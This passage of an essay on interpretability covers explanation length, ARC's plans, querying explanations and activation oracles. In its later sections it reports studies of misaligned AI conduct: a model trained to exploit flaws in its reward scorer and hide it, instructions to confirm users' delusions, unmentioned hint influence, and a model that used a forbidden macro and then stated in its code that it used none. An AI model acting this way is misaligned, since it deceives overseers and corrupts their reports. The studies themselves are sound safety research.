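so taking facts as given can shorten an explanation only by about as many bits as the facts contain. The explanation and the facts together are as long as before, and nobody can use the explanation to do the network's task without getting the facts from somewhere.

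The inequality holds whatever F is, so it doesn't settle what should count as a fact. For the capitals network, someone could split the same 1,445 bits in several ways:

| What the explanation takes as given | Bits in the given facts | Bits left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | about 1,445 |
| Which capitals are in the northern half | about 196 | about 1,249 |
| The ranking of the capitals | about 1,245 | about 200 |
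| Every answer | about 1,445 | almost none |

The list of answers is 39,800 bits long when written out, but its shortest description is the rule and the ranking, so it counts as only 1,445 bits. The total is the same for every split, so looking for the shortest total won't identify the right split. If every answer is a given fact, the explanation is almost empty, and anyone could "explain" any network by calling everything it does a fact.

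The last split, which takes the list of answers as given, is unfaithful to a network that stores latitudes, because that network contains no such list. Requiring the facts to be about the world wouldn't rule this split out, since each answer, such as that Oslo is further north than Nairobi, is also a fact about the world. The same split is correct for the network that stores a table of answers, because that network has almost no machinery. Researchers therefore have to look inside a network to tell its facts from its machinery.

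Whoever writes the explanation also has to choose whether the given facts, F, are the true facts or the facts as the network has stored them. Suppose the network wrongly places Oslo south of Rome. If F is the true ranking, the explanation needs a correction of about 8 bits to name Oslo and 8 more to give its wrong place, which lengthens it from 200 bits to 216. If F is the network's own ranking, the length stays at 200 bits, but the mistake is hidden among the given facts. The true ranking is better for catching errors, even though the network's own ranking gives a simpler account of how the network works.

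### What the reader already knows

We can also take as given everything a particular reader already knows, which we call R. The relevant length is then K(B|R). For the capitals network, this is 200 bits for a geographer who knows every latitude and 1,445 bits for someone who knows none.

Gauderis and colleagues also make the complexity of an explanation depend on the reader's goals, prior beliefs and ability to compute, though they don't use this formula. They divide the complexity into a representation cost and an interpretation cost. The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the model's parts and how they fit together, and it depends only on the model. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to connect those parts to concepts the reader has, and it grows with the distance between what the parts do and the reader's picture of the subject. They prove that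 the shortest version of the explanation is never longer than the sum of the two costs.

A shorter description of the model can therefore make an explanation worse. Suppose a new way of dividing a network into parts saves 300 bits of representation cost, but the new parts match familiar concepts so badly that connecting them takes 400 extra bits. The total rises by 100 bits. According to Gauderis and colleagues, researchers have mostly worked on the representation cost because it is easier to measure and reduce. They usually hope that the patterns a network relies on are also ones that people find natural. Gauderis and colleagues treat this hope as a conjecture, and none of their theorems assumes it.

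Counting only what the reader doesn't know is close to how people explain things to each other. A mechanic doesn't start by explaining to a driver what a wheel is. But this approach is less useful when the network has learned things the reader doesn't know. A language model is trained on far more text than anyone could read, and a network trained on scientific data may have learned patterns that no scientist has noticed. An explanation of such a network could be long for every human reader, even if the network's machinery were simple.

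### Which facts to take as given

The lack of a unique split is a practical problem for ARC. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who put the plan's chance of success at about zero, described this problem in a 2025 series of posts on the obstacles ARC faces. ARC recommends the posts to readers who want to understand objections to its work.

Matolcsi worries most about empirical regularities, which are patterns in the training data that have no further explanation inside the network. For example, when someone types "Barack" into GPT-2, it outputs "Obama". The reason involves the 2008 election, the conditions that led to it and ultimately all of history. Because that reason lies outside GPT-2, an explanation of GPT-2 has to accept the pattern as a brute fact.

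But if researchers accept some facts without explanation, they need a way to decide which facts they still have to explain. Someone could say that a model behaves well in tests whenever it is prompted to, and that this too is just a regularity in the data. If researchers took that as given, their explanation would not help them find out whether the model was only pretending. Matolcsi saw no clear way to separate the facts that can be taken as given from those that can't.

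Paul Christiano replied in 2026, after returning to ARC. He proposed first learning facts about the training distribution, the source of the training data, and then explaining the network's behaviour mechanistically while taking those facts for granted. This is a relative explanation, with the added rule that simple facts are preferred when choosing F. He thinks this rule makes a sharp line unnecessary.

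The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and a tiny set of the model's parameters represents it. Christiano considers the statement "This model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it exactly requires specifying which model "this model" is. Spelling out "Obama" takes about 24 bits, whereas the weights of a small language model take up 28 billion bits. Christiano hopes to end up with a huge collection of small facts, corresponding very roughly to a subset of the model's parameters, from which an algorithm could derive how well the model performs.

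If someone trains a network on the inputs and outputs of a randomly chosen function, the best available explanation is just a list of those inputs and outputs. Christiano doesn't think this will be true of the models that matter for safety. A model has to do interesting internal work before it can be misaligned, and algorithms for planning, memory and inference have consequences that can be worked out from the algorithms themselves.

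When Matolcsi wrote the posts, ARC's researchers imagined that they might have to accept "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact, meaning a regularity with no explanation. Christiano says this prospect was frightening, because if the value of a queen could be a brute fact, "the model tells the truth" could be one too. He now holds that everything in a purely computational system needs an explanation, and that only data from an unknown source may contribute brute facts. Chess is purely computational, since its rules and the two players' programs determine every game.

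Christiano's example is a model that becomes 96.2 per cent less likely to beat a certain opponent after losing its queen. He thinks it should be possible to derive that figure from the model's workings more accurately than by playing a number of games. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) make a similar conjecture about how often one chess network beats another. They assume that the estimator can use a record of how training selected the weights, and they call the conjecture bold. Nobody has yet done this for a chess network.

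Christiano's preference for simple facts gives a reason to treat the two kinds of regularity differently, but it depends on how one measures simplicity. AlphaZero has low Kolmogorov complexity, so "AlphaZero never loses on purpose" is a simple statement by that measure. The same is true of statements about a language model if its training data is among the given facts, because a short program could then specify the model by retraining it. To exclude such statements, the measure has to limit computing time as well as program length. Christiano seems to have something like this in mind, since he appeals to the hypotheses that a machine learning system would adopt.

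The rule also needs a clean separation between the data and the model. "Replies in the training data are polite" is a simple fact about the data, and taking it as given is harmless because someone would still have to show from the weights that the model's own replies are polite. The separation is less clean when a developer trains a model on a selection of its own outputs, since the data then depends on the model. Christiano considers an extreme case, in which the source of the data filters out every sample on which the model would misbehave. He grants that this is possible, but says no learner would settle on such a complicated hypothesis.

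The remaining step is to separate the facts from the machinery in a real model. Christiano states an expectation about this step but gives no method for it. *Returning to ARC* lists this separation among the ambitious goals that ARC has not yet reached.

### Measuring the inputs and calculating the rest

Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, explains why it makes sense to treat the world and the model differently. Someone has to count how often people ask a chatbot for homework help and how often for relationship advice, because reasoning about the chatbot won't reveal it. Counting is less trustworthy for learning about the model, because training has pushed the model's weights towards whatever looks good to people, and possibly towards fooling them. Nothing has pushed the world in that direction, except in a case Winer mentions, data poisoning, where somebody deliberately plants misleading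 examples.

Winer's simplest example has a single input, x, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with known variance σ² and unknown mean. The aim is to estimate the average output of a network f from T samples of x.

The ordinary method runs the network on all T samples and averages the outputs. Its expected squared error is Var(f)/T, where Var(f) is the variance of the network's output.

Winer's alternative has two steps:

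1. Average the samples of x to estimate the mean of the Gaussian. The expected squared error of this estimate is σ²/T.
2. Calculate the network's average output over a Gaussian with that mean, without running the network on any of the samples.

All the error in this method comes from the first step. If the estimated mean is slightly wrong, the calculated output is wrong by that amount multiplied by Cov(f, x)/σ², where Cov(f, x) is the covariance of output and input, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. For large T, the expected squared error is therefore about

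(σ²/T) × (Cov(f, x)/σ²)² = ρ² × Var(f)/T,

where ρ is the correlation between the input and the output. Both methods improve in proportion to 1/T, but ρ² is at most 1, so the second has the smaller error unless the output is a straight-line function of the input. The ordinary method picks up every variation in the output, while the two-step method is affected only by variation that goes along with the input.

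The size of the advantage depends on the network. The table compares two very small networks, assuming a true mean of 0, a variance of 1 and 100 samples.

| What the network outputs | True average | Typical error of ordinary sampling | Typical error of the two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| x if x is positive, otherwise 0 | 0.399 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| 1 if x is above 3, otherwise 0 | 0.00135 | 0.0037 | 0.0005 |

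For the first network, the improvement is small. The second network responds only to a rare event, and in 87 per cent of cases none of the 100 samples is above 3, so ordinary sampling gives an estimate of zero. The two-step method typically comes within about a third of the right answer, even in those cases.

In this example, the learned fact is a single number, the mean. The explanation takes it as given, and everything after it is calculation.

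However, the calculation depends on the assumption that the inputs follow a bell curve. Suppose that one input in 100 has the value 5 and the rest follow the original bell curve. The second network then outputs 1 about 1.13 per cent of the time. With unlimited samples, the two-step method would estimate a mean of 0.05 and give an answer of 0.16 per cent, about seven times too low, while ordinary sampling would give the right answer. Winer acknowledges that the method needs a prior assumption about the input distribution. This assumption could be much more flexible than a bell curve, such as the output of an image-generating network with unknown weights, but a mistake in it would be hard to notice in the rare cases that ARC cares about most.

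The second step is also much harder for a large network than for these two. Wu and colleagues can carry it out for wide networks with random weights and a known Gaussian input. They list trained networks and inputs known only through examples as open problems. In earlier work on real data, as Wu and colleagues describe it, a group led by Fischer measured summary statistics of the inputs in each class and used them to train small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The group took these statistics as the facts and calculated how the network transformed them. But their implementation mostly assumed the network's internal numbers followed a Gaussian, which is a rough approximation.

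### Apples, the Moon and a theory the model never learned

A preference for simple facts can lead to explanations that go beyond the network. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has no theory connecting them. By most standards, an explanation would be better if it derived both from gravity. A search for good explanations might therefore spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned. This could take arbitrarily more computing time than training did, and the search might run out of time before it reached anything to do with deception. ARC called the problem of directing a limited search to the right questions "capacity allocation".

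Someone else in the discussion thought that training had already solved this problem without anyone defining which facts were axioms. A network doesn't have room to store "apples fall", "pears fall" and every similar fact separately, so training has to find a general pattern, but the network simply memorizes that "Obama" follows "Barack". A search for explanations could make the same choices if researchers scored its results in the right way. The reply was that training makes these choices according to what improves performance. A hidden intention to deceive may not improve performance, so a search that imitated training might not explain it.

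Christiano replies that ARC's plan has changed and no longer needs capacity allocation to explain the machinery. Since the estimator G_m(X|π) works out the unstructured details itself, nobody has to decide in advance which of them to explain. This would answer Matolcsi's objection if ARC could build such an estimator for trained networks, but it has not yet done so.

Christiano agrees that there must be some way to choose which facts about the data to include. He would learn these facts with the same flexible methods that machine learning uses and score them by how well they predict. He expects this to select roughly the facts that the model has learned.

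A preference for simple facts would select gravity only if gravity accounted for enough facts. Suppose it takes 30 bits to state that apples fall, 30 bits to state that the Moon orbits the Earth, and 500 bits to state a theory that implies both. The two facts are shorter to state separately. If the data also contained tides, planets and cannonballs, the theory might be shorter, and the preference would then favour it whether or not the model had found it. Christiano can answer that a learner with about the same methods and computing time as training would usually miss what the model missed. That is plausible, but two learners with the same data and budget could still find different patterns.

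Matolcsi considered two ways to narrow the search. The first is to explain only the model's thinking and leave out its beliefs about the world. But researchers might not be able to separate the two, and the thinking could contain puzzles that the model can't explain, just as people don't know the causes of much of their own psychology. The second is to reward the search only for explaining things the model knows. Matolcsi thought ARC would probably need to do this, but worried that it treats the model too much like a person, since it hardly makes sense to ask what a network understands if it only finds the second-largest number in a list.

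Christiano argues that if researchers learn everything about the environment that they need to predict a model's loss, they will know at least everything the model could have learned. They then don't have to ask what the model understands. This is plausible because a model learns a fact in training only if the fact lowers the loss, so a full account of the loss should include that fact. Even rare facts would be worth including, since a fact that comes up once in a million tokens and saves 10 bits each time would save 10 million bits over a trillion tokens, far more than it takes to state the fact.

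But the words "at least" leave part of Matolcsi's objection unanswered. Christiano's argument shows that the explanation wouldn't contain too little information, but the gravity example was about an explanation that contains too much and takes too long to find. A full account of the loss could include facts that the model never learned.

Winer's version stays closer to the model, because every fact the model learns during training would also go into the explanation. Suppose a model learns that certain compounds would improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, and no person knows this. The explanation would include the same fact, so an estimate of the chance of catastrophe would still account for the danger. For this to work, someone has to watch training from the beginning. Matolcsi points out that a developer might only be further training a model it built years earlier, and ARC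 might then have to ask the company to start over.

### Calculators, shop workers and other outside help

Many models now use tools, so their success depends on things that aren't in their weights. If a model solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that the Python interpreter works. If it searches the internet or talks to people, the explanation would need facts about those too. ARC had concluded that the explanation should contain as much information about them as the model has. Matolcsi objected that an explanation limited to the model's beliefs would explain why the model predicts that it will succeed, while ARC wanted to explain why it does succeed.

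Christiano replies that the aim is still to explain the model's real success, and that the explanation may include facts about the environment, such as that a calculator returns accurate results. Researchers would learn these facts from data, by predicting the intermediate quantities that the model's success depends on.

Suppose measurements show that a calculator is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and an analysis of the model shows that it enters the correct sum and copies the result properly on 98 per cent of problems. If the two kinds of error are independent and any error makes the answer wrong, the model should be right about 97.9 per cent of the time. The first figure comes from measuring the calculator and the second from analysing the model, and neither is a belief the model holds. If someone later replaced the calculator with a faulty one, we could also use the explanation to identify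 which assumption had failed.

This argument resolves the puzzle about what is being explained, but it doesn't provide a way to learn the facts about something as large as the internet. Christiano admits that this part of the plan has received less attention, though he feels good about it. He thinks that if ARC fails here, it will probably also have failed with networks that work only in a well-defined environment, such as a Python interpreter.

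Matolcsi's last difficulty concerns explanations that appeal to goals. Most people can explain why a shop has food in the morning without knowing where the food came from. It is enough to say that the shop employs competent people whose job is to fill the shelves. In a world full of people and AI systems, any short explanation would have to include such steps.

The same kind of explanation can hide what ARC wants to find. For example, an AI might guard a diamond in a vault while its owners check on the diamond through a camera. "The AI is very competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" explains why the camera shows one, but it is true whether the AI protects the diamond or lets a thief take it and puts a photograph in front of the camera. The same problem arises if the AI builds another AI or hires people to do the guarding, because an explanation that relies on their goals doesn't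 show whether they achieve them honestly.

Christiano agrees with Matolcsi about the case where one AI builds another. The first AI will be unsure whether the new one is aligned, and ARC doesn't promise that an aligned AI will manage to align its successors. ARC would offer AIs that do research the same techniques it offers human researchers. Christiano is conceding a limit on what the plan covers, but this doesn't settle how far an explanation may rely on goals.

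Christiano's split suggests a partial answer. Researchers can learn facts about the environment from data, such as "shop workers fill the shelves", and take them as given. But they would have to derive statements about the model, such as "this AI wants to protect the diamond", from the model's workings. This division stops working when the model can influence the people or systems around it. If the AI hires the guards, its actions partly determine what they do, so taking the guards' behavior as given could hide a plan that relies on them.

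### Whether the problem can wait

ARC has mostly put empirical regularities aside and worked on networks with formally defined tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Matolcsi accepted this as a warm-up but feared it would avoid the most worrying questions.

Another ARC researcher at first disagreed with Matolcsi about how much this mattered, and thought a well-developed theory of heuristic explanations would be valuable in itself if people could apply it convincingly to neural networks. Matolcsi asked for a valuable use that didn't depend on empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, the researcher conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid them, because any model advanced enough to be dangerous will have learned from real data.

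The one possible exception they found was estimating the chance of a catastrophe when both the inputs and the catastrophe have exact mathematical definitions. The researcher didn't find this compelling because few real dangers have such definitions. Even when one does, the model has learned from real data, so explaining what it does might require facts from that data.

A commenter suggested supplying the definitions with two other networks, one that generates realistic inputs from random numbers and one that judges whether the model's response is catastrophic. How often the model causes a catastrophe would then be a purely mathematical question, with no unknown source of data. Someone replied that the generating network can produce realistic inputs only because it has learned from real data, so its weights contain the facts that the researchers were trying to leave out, and they would have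 to explain that network too.

In the formal split, the suggestion moves F into a second network but doesn't reduce K(F). It does give F a definite form, which may be useful because an algorithm can work with a generating network more easily than with "the world".

The ARC researcher still preferred to develop heuristic explanations first, expecting the questions about empirical regularities to be more concrete afterwards, but agreed that both deserved some work. Christiano also thinks this order is right. He considers explaining purely computational systems the hard part, and says ARC could test his ideas about real data fairly quickly once it had succeeded there. If ARC fails with those systems, he adds, it won't be able to excuse the failure by calling what it couldn't explain an empirical regularity.

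## Letting the explanation query the model

A relative explanation takes the facts as given, so someone has to supply them. A querying explanation lets the reader get each fact from the network when they need it. For the capitals network, this explanation consists of the 200-bit rule and permission to call the part of the network that stores latitudes. To compare Norway and Kenya, a reader makes two calls, gets about 60 degrees north for Oslo and 1 degree south for Nairobi, and compares them without needing the other 198 latitudes.

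The reader also needs instructions for finding and decoding the stored latitudes. An explanation this short is consistent with the theorem in *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, which covers only standalone explanations. But the reader needs access to the network and has to trust what it returns.

### When "run the model" counts as an explanation

If readers may query the network without restriction, an explanation can just tell them to ask the network each question and copy its answer. This instruction takes perhaps 20 bits to write down, and it is complete, because readers can use it to work out everything the network does without error. But it applies equally to a network that compares latitudes, one that looks up answers in a table, and a chatbot, so it explains none of them. The conditional complexity of a network's behaviour given the network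 itself is close to zero, for the same reason that K(x|x) is.

One fix is to allow queries for facts but not for answers. In the capitals network, each query could name only one country, so the rule would have to supply the comparison. This restriction also separates the two kinds of network. A network that stores only a table of answers can't return latitudes, so the explanation fails there, as it should. The restriction is harder to state for a language model, because the answer to "What comes after 'Barack'?" is both a learned fact and the model's answer. Deciding which queries to allow is much the same problem as deciding which facts a relative explanation may take as given.

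Another fix is to count every bit the network returns toward the length of the explanation. Suppose each latitude takes 8 bits, enough to give 200 capitals different values. A reader could also have the network compare pairs of capitals until they had ranked all 200, then infer the remaining answers from the ranking. A standard sorting method needs at most 1,345 comparisons. The table assumes that the sorting rule also takes 200 bits.

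| How the reader gets all 39,800 answers | Bits to write down | Bits the network returns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every pair | 20 | 39,800 | 39,820 |
| Look up each latitude once and compare | 200 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| Run the model on enough pairs to rank the capitals | 200 | at most 1,345 | at most 1,545 |

Counting what the network returns toward the explanation's total length makes "run the model on every pair" by far the longest option. Sorting is the shortest, but neither network works that way, so a low total doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. For a single question, running the model still takes the fewest bits, at 21 compared with 216 for two latitudes. The length argument also applies again, because a reader could write down everything the network returned and attach it to the explanation. The result would stand alone, so the total can't be much smaller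 than the shortest stand-alone explanation.

A third repair is to limit the number of calls and then test readers on questions they haven't put to the network. Someone who can only run the model would have to guess and would get about half right, while someone with the rule could make 200 calls and then answer everything. Sorting the capitals would also pass this test, but it would fail a stricter one in which an experimenter changes the network. If the experimenter overwrites the stored latitude of Almaty with that of Astana, a reader with the rule needs only one new call to predict the answers to all 398 questions about Kazakhstan. Someone who had only sorted the capitals would have no reason to expect that changing one stored number would have this effect.

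Researchers already use some of these ideas. Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) describes an explanation that calls parts of a network without explaining them. ARC requires its estimators to handle randomly chosen questions and limits their computing time, which is a kind of penalty. The penalty per bit in the table is an illustration, not a published method.

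### Knowledge too large to write down

Barnes was explaining a proposal from Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020). Christiano was concerned with safety rather than the length of explanations. A network can fit its training data by relying on a pattern that no person would believe in, and then fail when conditions change.

In Barnes's example, people want to sort photographs of dogs by breed. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in the unlabelled ones stand on grass. A network might learn that a photograph with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. People would find it more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

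Christiano's idea is to search for a body of background knowledge, Z, such as a set of instructions for recognising breeds. The best Z is the one that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y|x,Z).

Prior(Z) is the probability people give Z before they see the data. P(y|x,Z) is the probability they would give the label y for photograph x if they took Z as given, and the sum runs over all the labelled photographs. Suppose the instruction about snow and the one about wolf-like dogs fit the labels equally well, but people find the snow instruction a thousand times less plausible. The snow instruction then scores about 10 bits lower, so the one about wolf-like dogs is preferred.

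This is the same kind of sum that Queloz and Beckmann use for compression, but with the signs reversed. Another difference is that human judgement determines the length of the model, so a plausible assumption counts as short.

Once the search has found the best Z, people use it to label a sample of the new photographs, and a network learns to imitate them on the rest. People therefore generalize from snow to grass, and the network only has to handle photographs like the ones they labeled. Because the answers come from people who rely on Z, a Z that leaves out something important leads to worse predictions, whereas an ordinary model that gives an answer and then a reason could invent the reason.

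To compete with an ordinary network, Z would have to contain everything useful that the network could learn from the same data. Christiano thought it might be a text trillions of words long, far larger than the network. He therefore suggested representing it with another model that would output the i-th word when given i, so nobody would have to write out the whole text. He preferred a version in which this model starts from a summary short enough to read and expands any part of it step by step. To label a photograph, people might watch two models debate what Z implies about it, each quoting a few relevant passages.

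*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) finds this fairly believable for individual predictions, since someone looking at a husky needs only the passages about similar dogs. It is much harder to judge whether all of Z is plausible, because people can examine only a small part of it at a time, and passages that look fine separately may contradict each other. Even 200 passages make 19,900 pairs to compare, and some contradictions appear only when three or more passages are read together.

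Christiano later became less optimistic about using a second model to represent Z. In replies below his post, he wrote that he expected Z to be roughly as large as the network's weights and to reflect the network's structure. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving also thought Z would likely end up being the weights. If so, the proposal still requires interpreting a network.

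Barnes had already described a version that starts from a network, in which Z is a set of weights with notes attached, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People can run the network and use the notes to interpret what happens, without knowing how neuron 327 detects ears. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling photographs, who would have to calculate edges and shapes pixel by pixel if given only text. If this person had working detectors for ears, tails and fur, they would only have to combine the results.

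This is a querying explanation in which the calls go to parts of the network. It works only if the notes are true. Someone could label a snow detector "husky detector", and the labelled photographs wouldn't reveal the mistake. Barnes hopes people would notice that the supposed husky detector responds to snow, with no contribution from ears, tail or fur, and judge the note implausible. But it is unclear what notes would let people spot a mistake in the explanation of a computation they don't already understand, such as predicting how proteins fold.

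Barnes called the scheme a research proposal rather than an algorithm. A later experiment comes close to it on a small scale. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Caleb Biddulph and colleagues kept a language model's weights fixed and had a second model repeatedly rewrite the first model's instructions to raise its score. Anything the process learned therefore had to be in the instructions. The researchers deliberately used scoring rules that rewarded bad behaviour, including one that rewarded the model for confirming users' delusions, but only if the users tended to trust AI.

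The resulting instructions stated this strategy openly, telling the model to check whether the user was trusting or sceptical and then confirm or debunk the user's belief accordingly. Models that learned the same task through weight changes very rarely mentioned this distinction in their written reasoning. The researchers could also delete the harmful instructions and keep the useful ones.

The instructions can be short because the model that follows them can already recognise a delusion and write a reply. They describe only what the process added and rely on the model for everything else, so the optimised text might not mention bad behaviour that the model already showed without instructions. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions scored as well as training the weights, so some of what the model learns in training may be hard to put into words.

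### Training models to describe themselves

Asking the model itself about its workings would be more convenient. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to answer such questions, and whether it answers them better than other models do. They kept a target model fixed and trained copies of it, or of other models, to explain it. They took the correct answers for training from existing interpretability experiments, not from the models' own accounts.

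One task was to describe what kind of text activates a given pattern in the target's internal numbers. For example, a pattern that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might represent city names. The researchers scored each description by using it to predict how strongly the pattern would respond to various texts. The scores below are the correlations between predicted and actual responses, multiplied by 100. The target was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights. The explainers were trained on descriptions of isolated features, so the results in both columns are for kinds of pattern they hadn't seen before.

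| Explainer | Internal numbers from ordinary text | Differences between two similar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained after aligning its internal numbers with the target's | 33.8 | 20.6 |

The trained copy of the target did best, although one rival was almost nine times larger. It also needed little data, reaching 71 per cent of its final score on held-out features with 0.8 per cent of the training examples, while Qwen reached 35 per cent.

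Li and colleagues call this advantage "privileged access". Much of it seems to come from the target and its copy sharing a format for their internal numbers. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, scored 49.3 on ordinary text, about the same as the target's own copy. The larger Llama improved from 12.6 to 33.8 with help translating the target's numbers into its own. So a copy of a network reads that network's internal numbers well, but this doesn't show that a network has insight into itself.

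In the second task, the researchers gave a model the words "Paris is the capital of", then replaced some of its internal numbers with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the output would change, and to what. Qwen was exactly right about itself 64.0 per cent of the time, and Llama was right about Qwen 54.1 per cent of the time. Llama scored 48.6 per cent on itself, and Qwen scored 41.7 per cent on Llama. Without training, both models scored about 5 per cent or less on themselves. But Qwen still scored 59.9 per cent when the researchers withheld the replacement numbers, so most of its accuracy didn't depend on seeing them.

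The third task used multiple-choice questions with an added line such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to predict what the target would answer without the hint. Qwen was right about itself 62.7 per cent of the time and about Llama 33.1 per cent. Llama was right about itself only 18.2 per cent of the time, so here Qwen explained Llama better than Llama did. Li and colleagues conclude that a good explainer must also be a capable enough model.

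Training generally made the models better at explaining themselves, though Llama's predictions of the new answer in the third task stayed close to chance. Someone who needs to know the outcome of an experiment on a model can still run it to be certain, so the trained explainers are more useful for deciding which experiments to run, especially when there are thousands of candidates.

### Turning internal numbers into text

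Other tools accept any question about a model's activations (its internal numbers). Pan and colleagues introduced this task in 2024 as LatentQA, and trained a model to answer questions about another model's instructions using only that other model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models on a wider range of such tasks.

An activation oracle is a further-trained copy of the target model. A researcher runs the target on a text, records its activations at one layer, and adds them to the oracle's own activations at reserved positions in a prompt. The rest of the prompt is an ordinary question, such as "Is this statement true?" The oracles were trained on about a million examples, which consisted of questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which words came just before or after the recorded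 activations.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. Twenty of these models gave users hints about a secret word but never output the word itself. The oracle identified the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that analyses the model's internals. On a task where models followed hidden instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four such tasks.

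Another test resembles the calls in the capitals example. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite food. They gave a model only the words "My name is" and a person's name, passed its activations to the oracle, and asked the oracle for one of the facts about that person. The answer was nowhere in the text, so the oracle couldn't succeed by reconstructing the input, as critics suspected earlier tools had done. Oracles for open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time. The models trained on the facts answered over 80 per cent of open questions correctly when asked directly.

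Such errors compound when an explanation needs two facts. If each latitude were right 14 per cent of the time, and errors were independent, both would be right in only 2 per cent of comparisons. That would rise to 12 per cent if each were right 35 per cent of the time, and to 64 per cent if each were right 80 per cent of the time. At present, asking the model directly is a much better way to get facts than asking an oracle about its activations. But direct questions can also fail. The models' accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers turned the same facts into yes-or-no questions.

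The oracles also often give wrong answers without expressing uncertainty, because Karvonen and colleagues didn't train them to do so. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) describes a separate test of released oracles on safety tasks, in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that mostly agree, although an oracle can repeat the same mistake.

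An oracle's failure to report something is also weak evidence that it is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between the information an activation contains and the information an oracle can put into words, and describes blind spots for particular concepts in oracles that were trained further. If an oracle reports no sign of deception, the activation may still contain one that the oracle can't express.

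A question can also introduce ideas into the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by 10 per cent in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a model's reply to a request to bypass electronic locks, it made up a story about a memorable brand name. The paper is mainly about a different tool, which works without questions.

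A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The researchers train them together to make the reconstruction as close as possible. They score the result by how much of the variation in the activations the reconstructions capture, where 0 means always guessing the average and 1 means a perfect match. The trained autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8, so the texts leave out 20% to 40% of the variation.

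An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The tool's texts mentioned Russian long before the model replied. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. A tool that only answers questions might have missed this, because nobody had known to ask about the user's native language.

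The researchers also tested whether the texts describe something that affects the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the text for the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. About half the time, the model wrote a line that fitted the new plan. In another test, they changed statements that even numbers would earn a reward to say that they would bring a penalty. The model then chose odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

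Even so, the texts contain many false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool may name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training, while the reconstructions improved. General themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the texts to form hypotheses, then testing those with other methods. These results fit Lindsey's caution about using such tools as the main line of defence.

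The tool is most useful for detecting what a model leaves out of its responses. The researchers checked 16 sets of test conversations for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised them as tests, using the tool's texts for 50 words sampled from each response. In real coding sessions, this method flagged 2 of 50 conversations, both about designing tests. In 10 of the 16 test sets, it flagged more than 5 per cent of conversations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. But in a scenario about blackmail, the model mentioned being tested more often than the tool detected it, and even the texts for words right next to those mentions showed no sign that the model recognised the test.

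Querying can also be interactive, with each question based on the previous answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent several tools, including a new one, and asked it to find out why a model had strange habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. They had trained the model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with the new tool could find this cause without seeing the model's training data, while agents with sparse autoencoders did no better than agents without them. The new tool helped agents connect the habits they had already seen to a common cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

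### Whether a self-explanation is only more output

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a model's account of its own answer isn't an explanation. Asking a model to justify an answer only makes it predict more text. An explanation of the mechanism would draw on the training data, weights or activations that produced the answer. If the model can't use this information when it writes its account, the account can't reflect it. Sarkar proposes calling such texts "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe.

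Sarkar's example is two New York lawyers who submitted a legal brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. That answer was no more trustworthy than the citations, since the same process produced both.

Experiments support the warning that models can misreport their own behaviour. Li and colleagues build on earlier work in which models changed their answers because of a hint but didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 0.4 per cent of cases, but its answer changed in about half of them. In another case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none.

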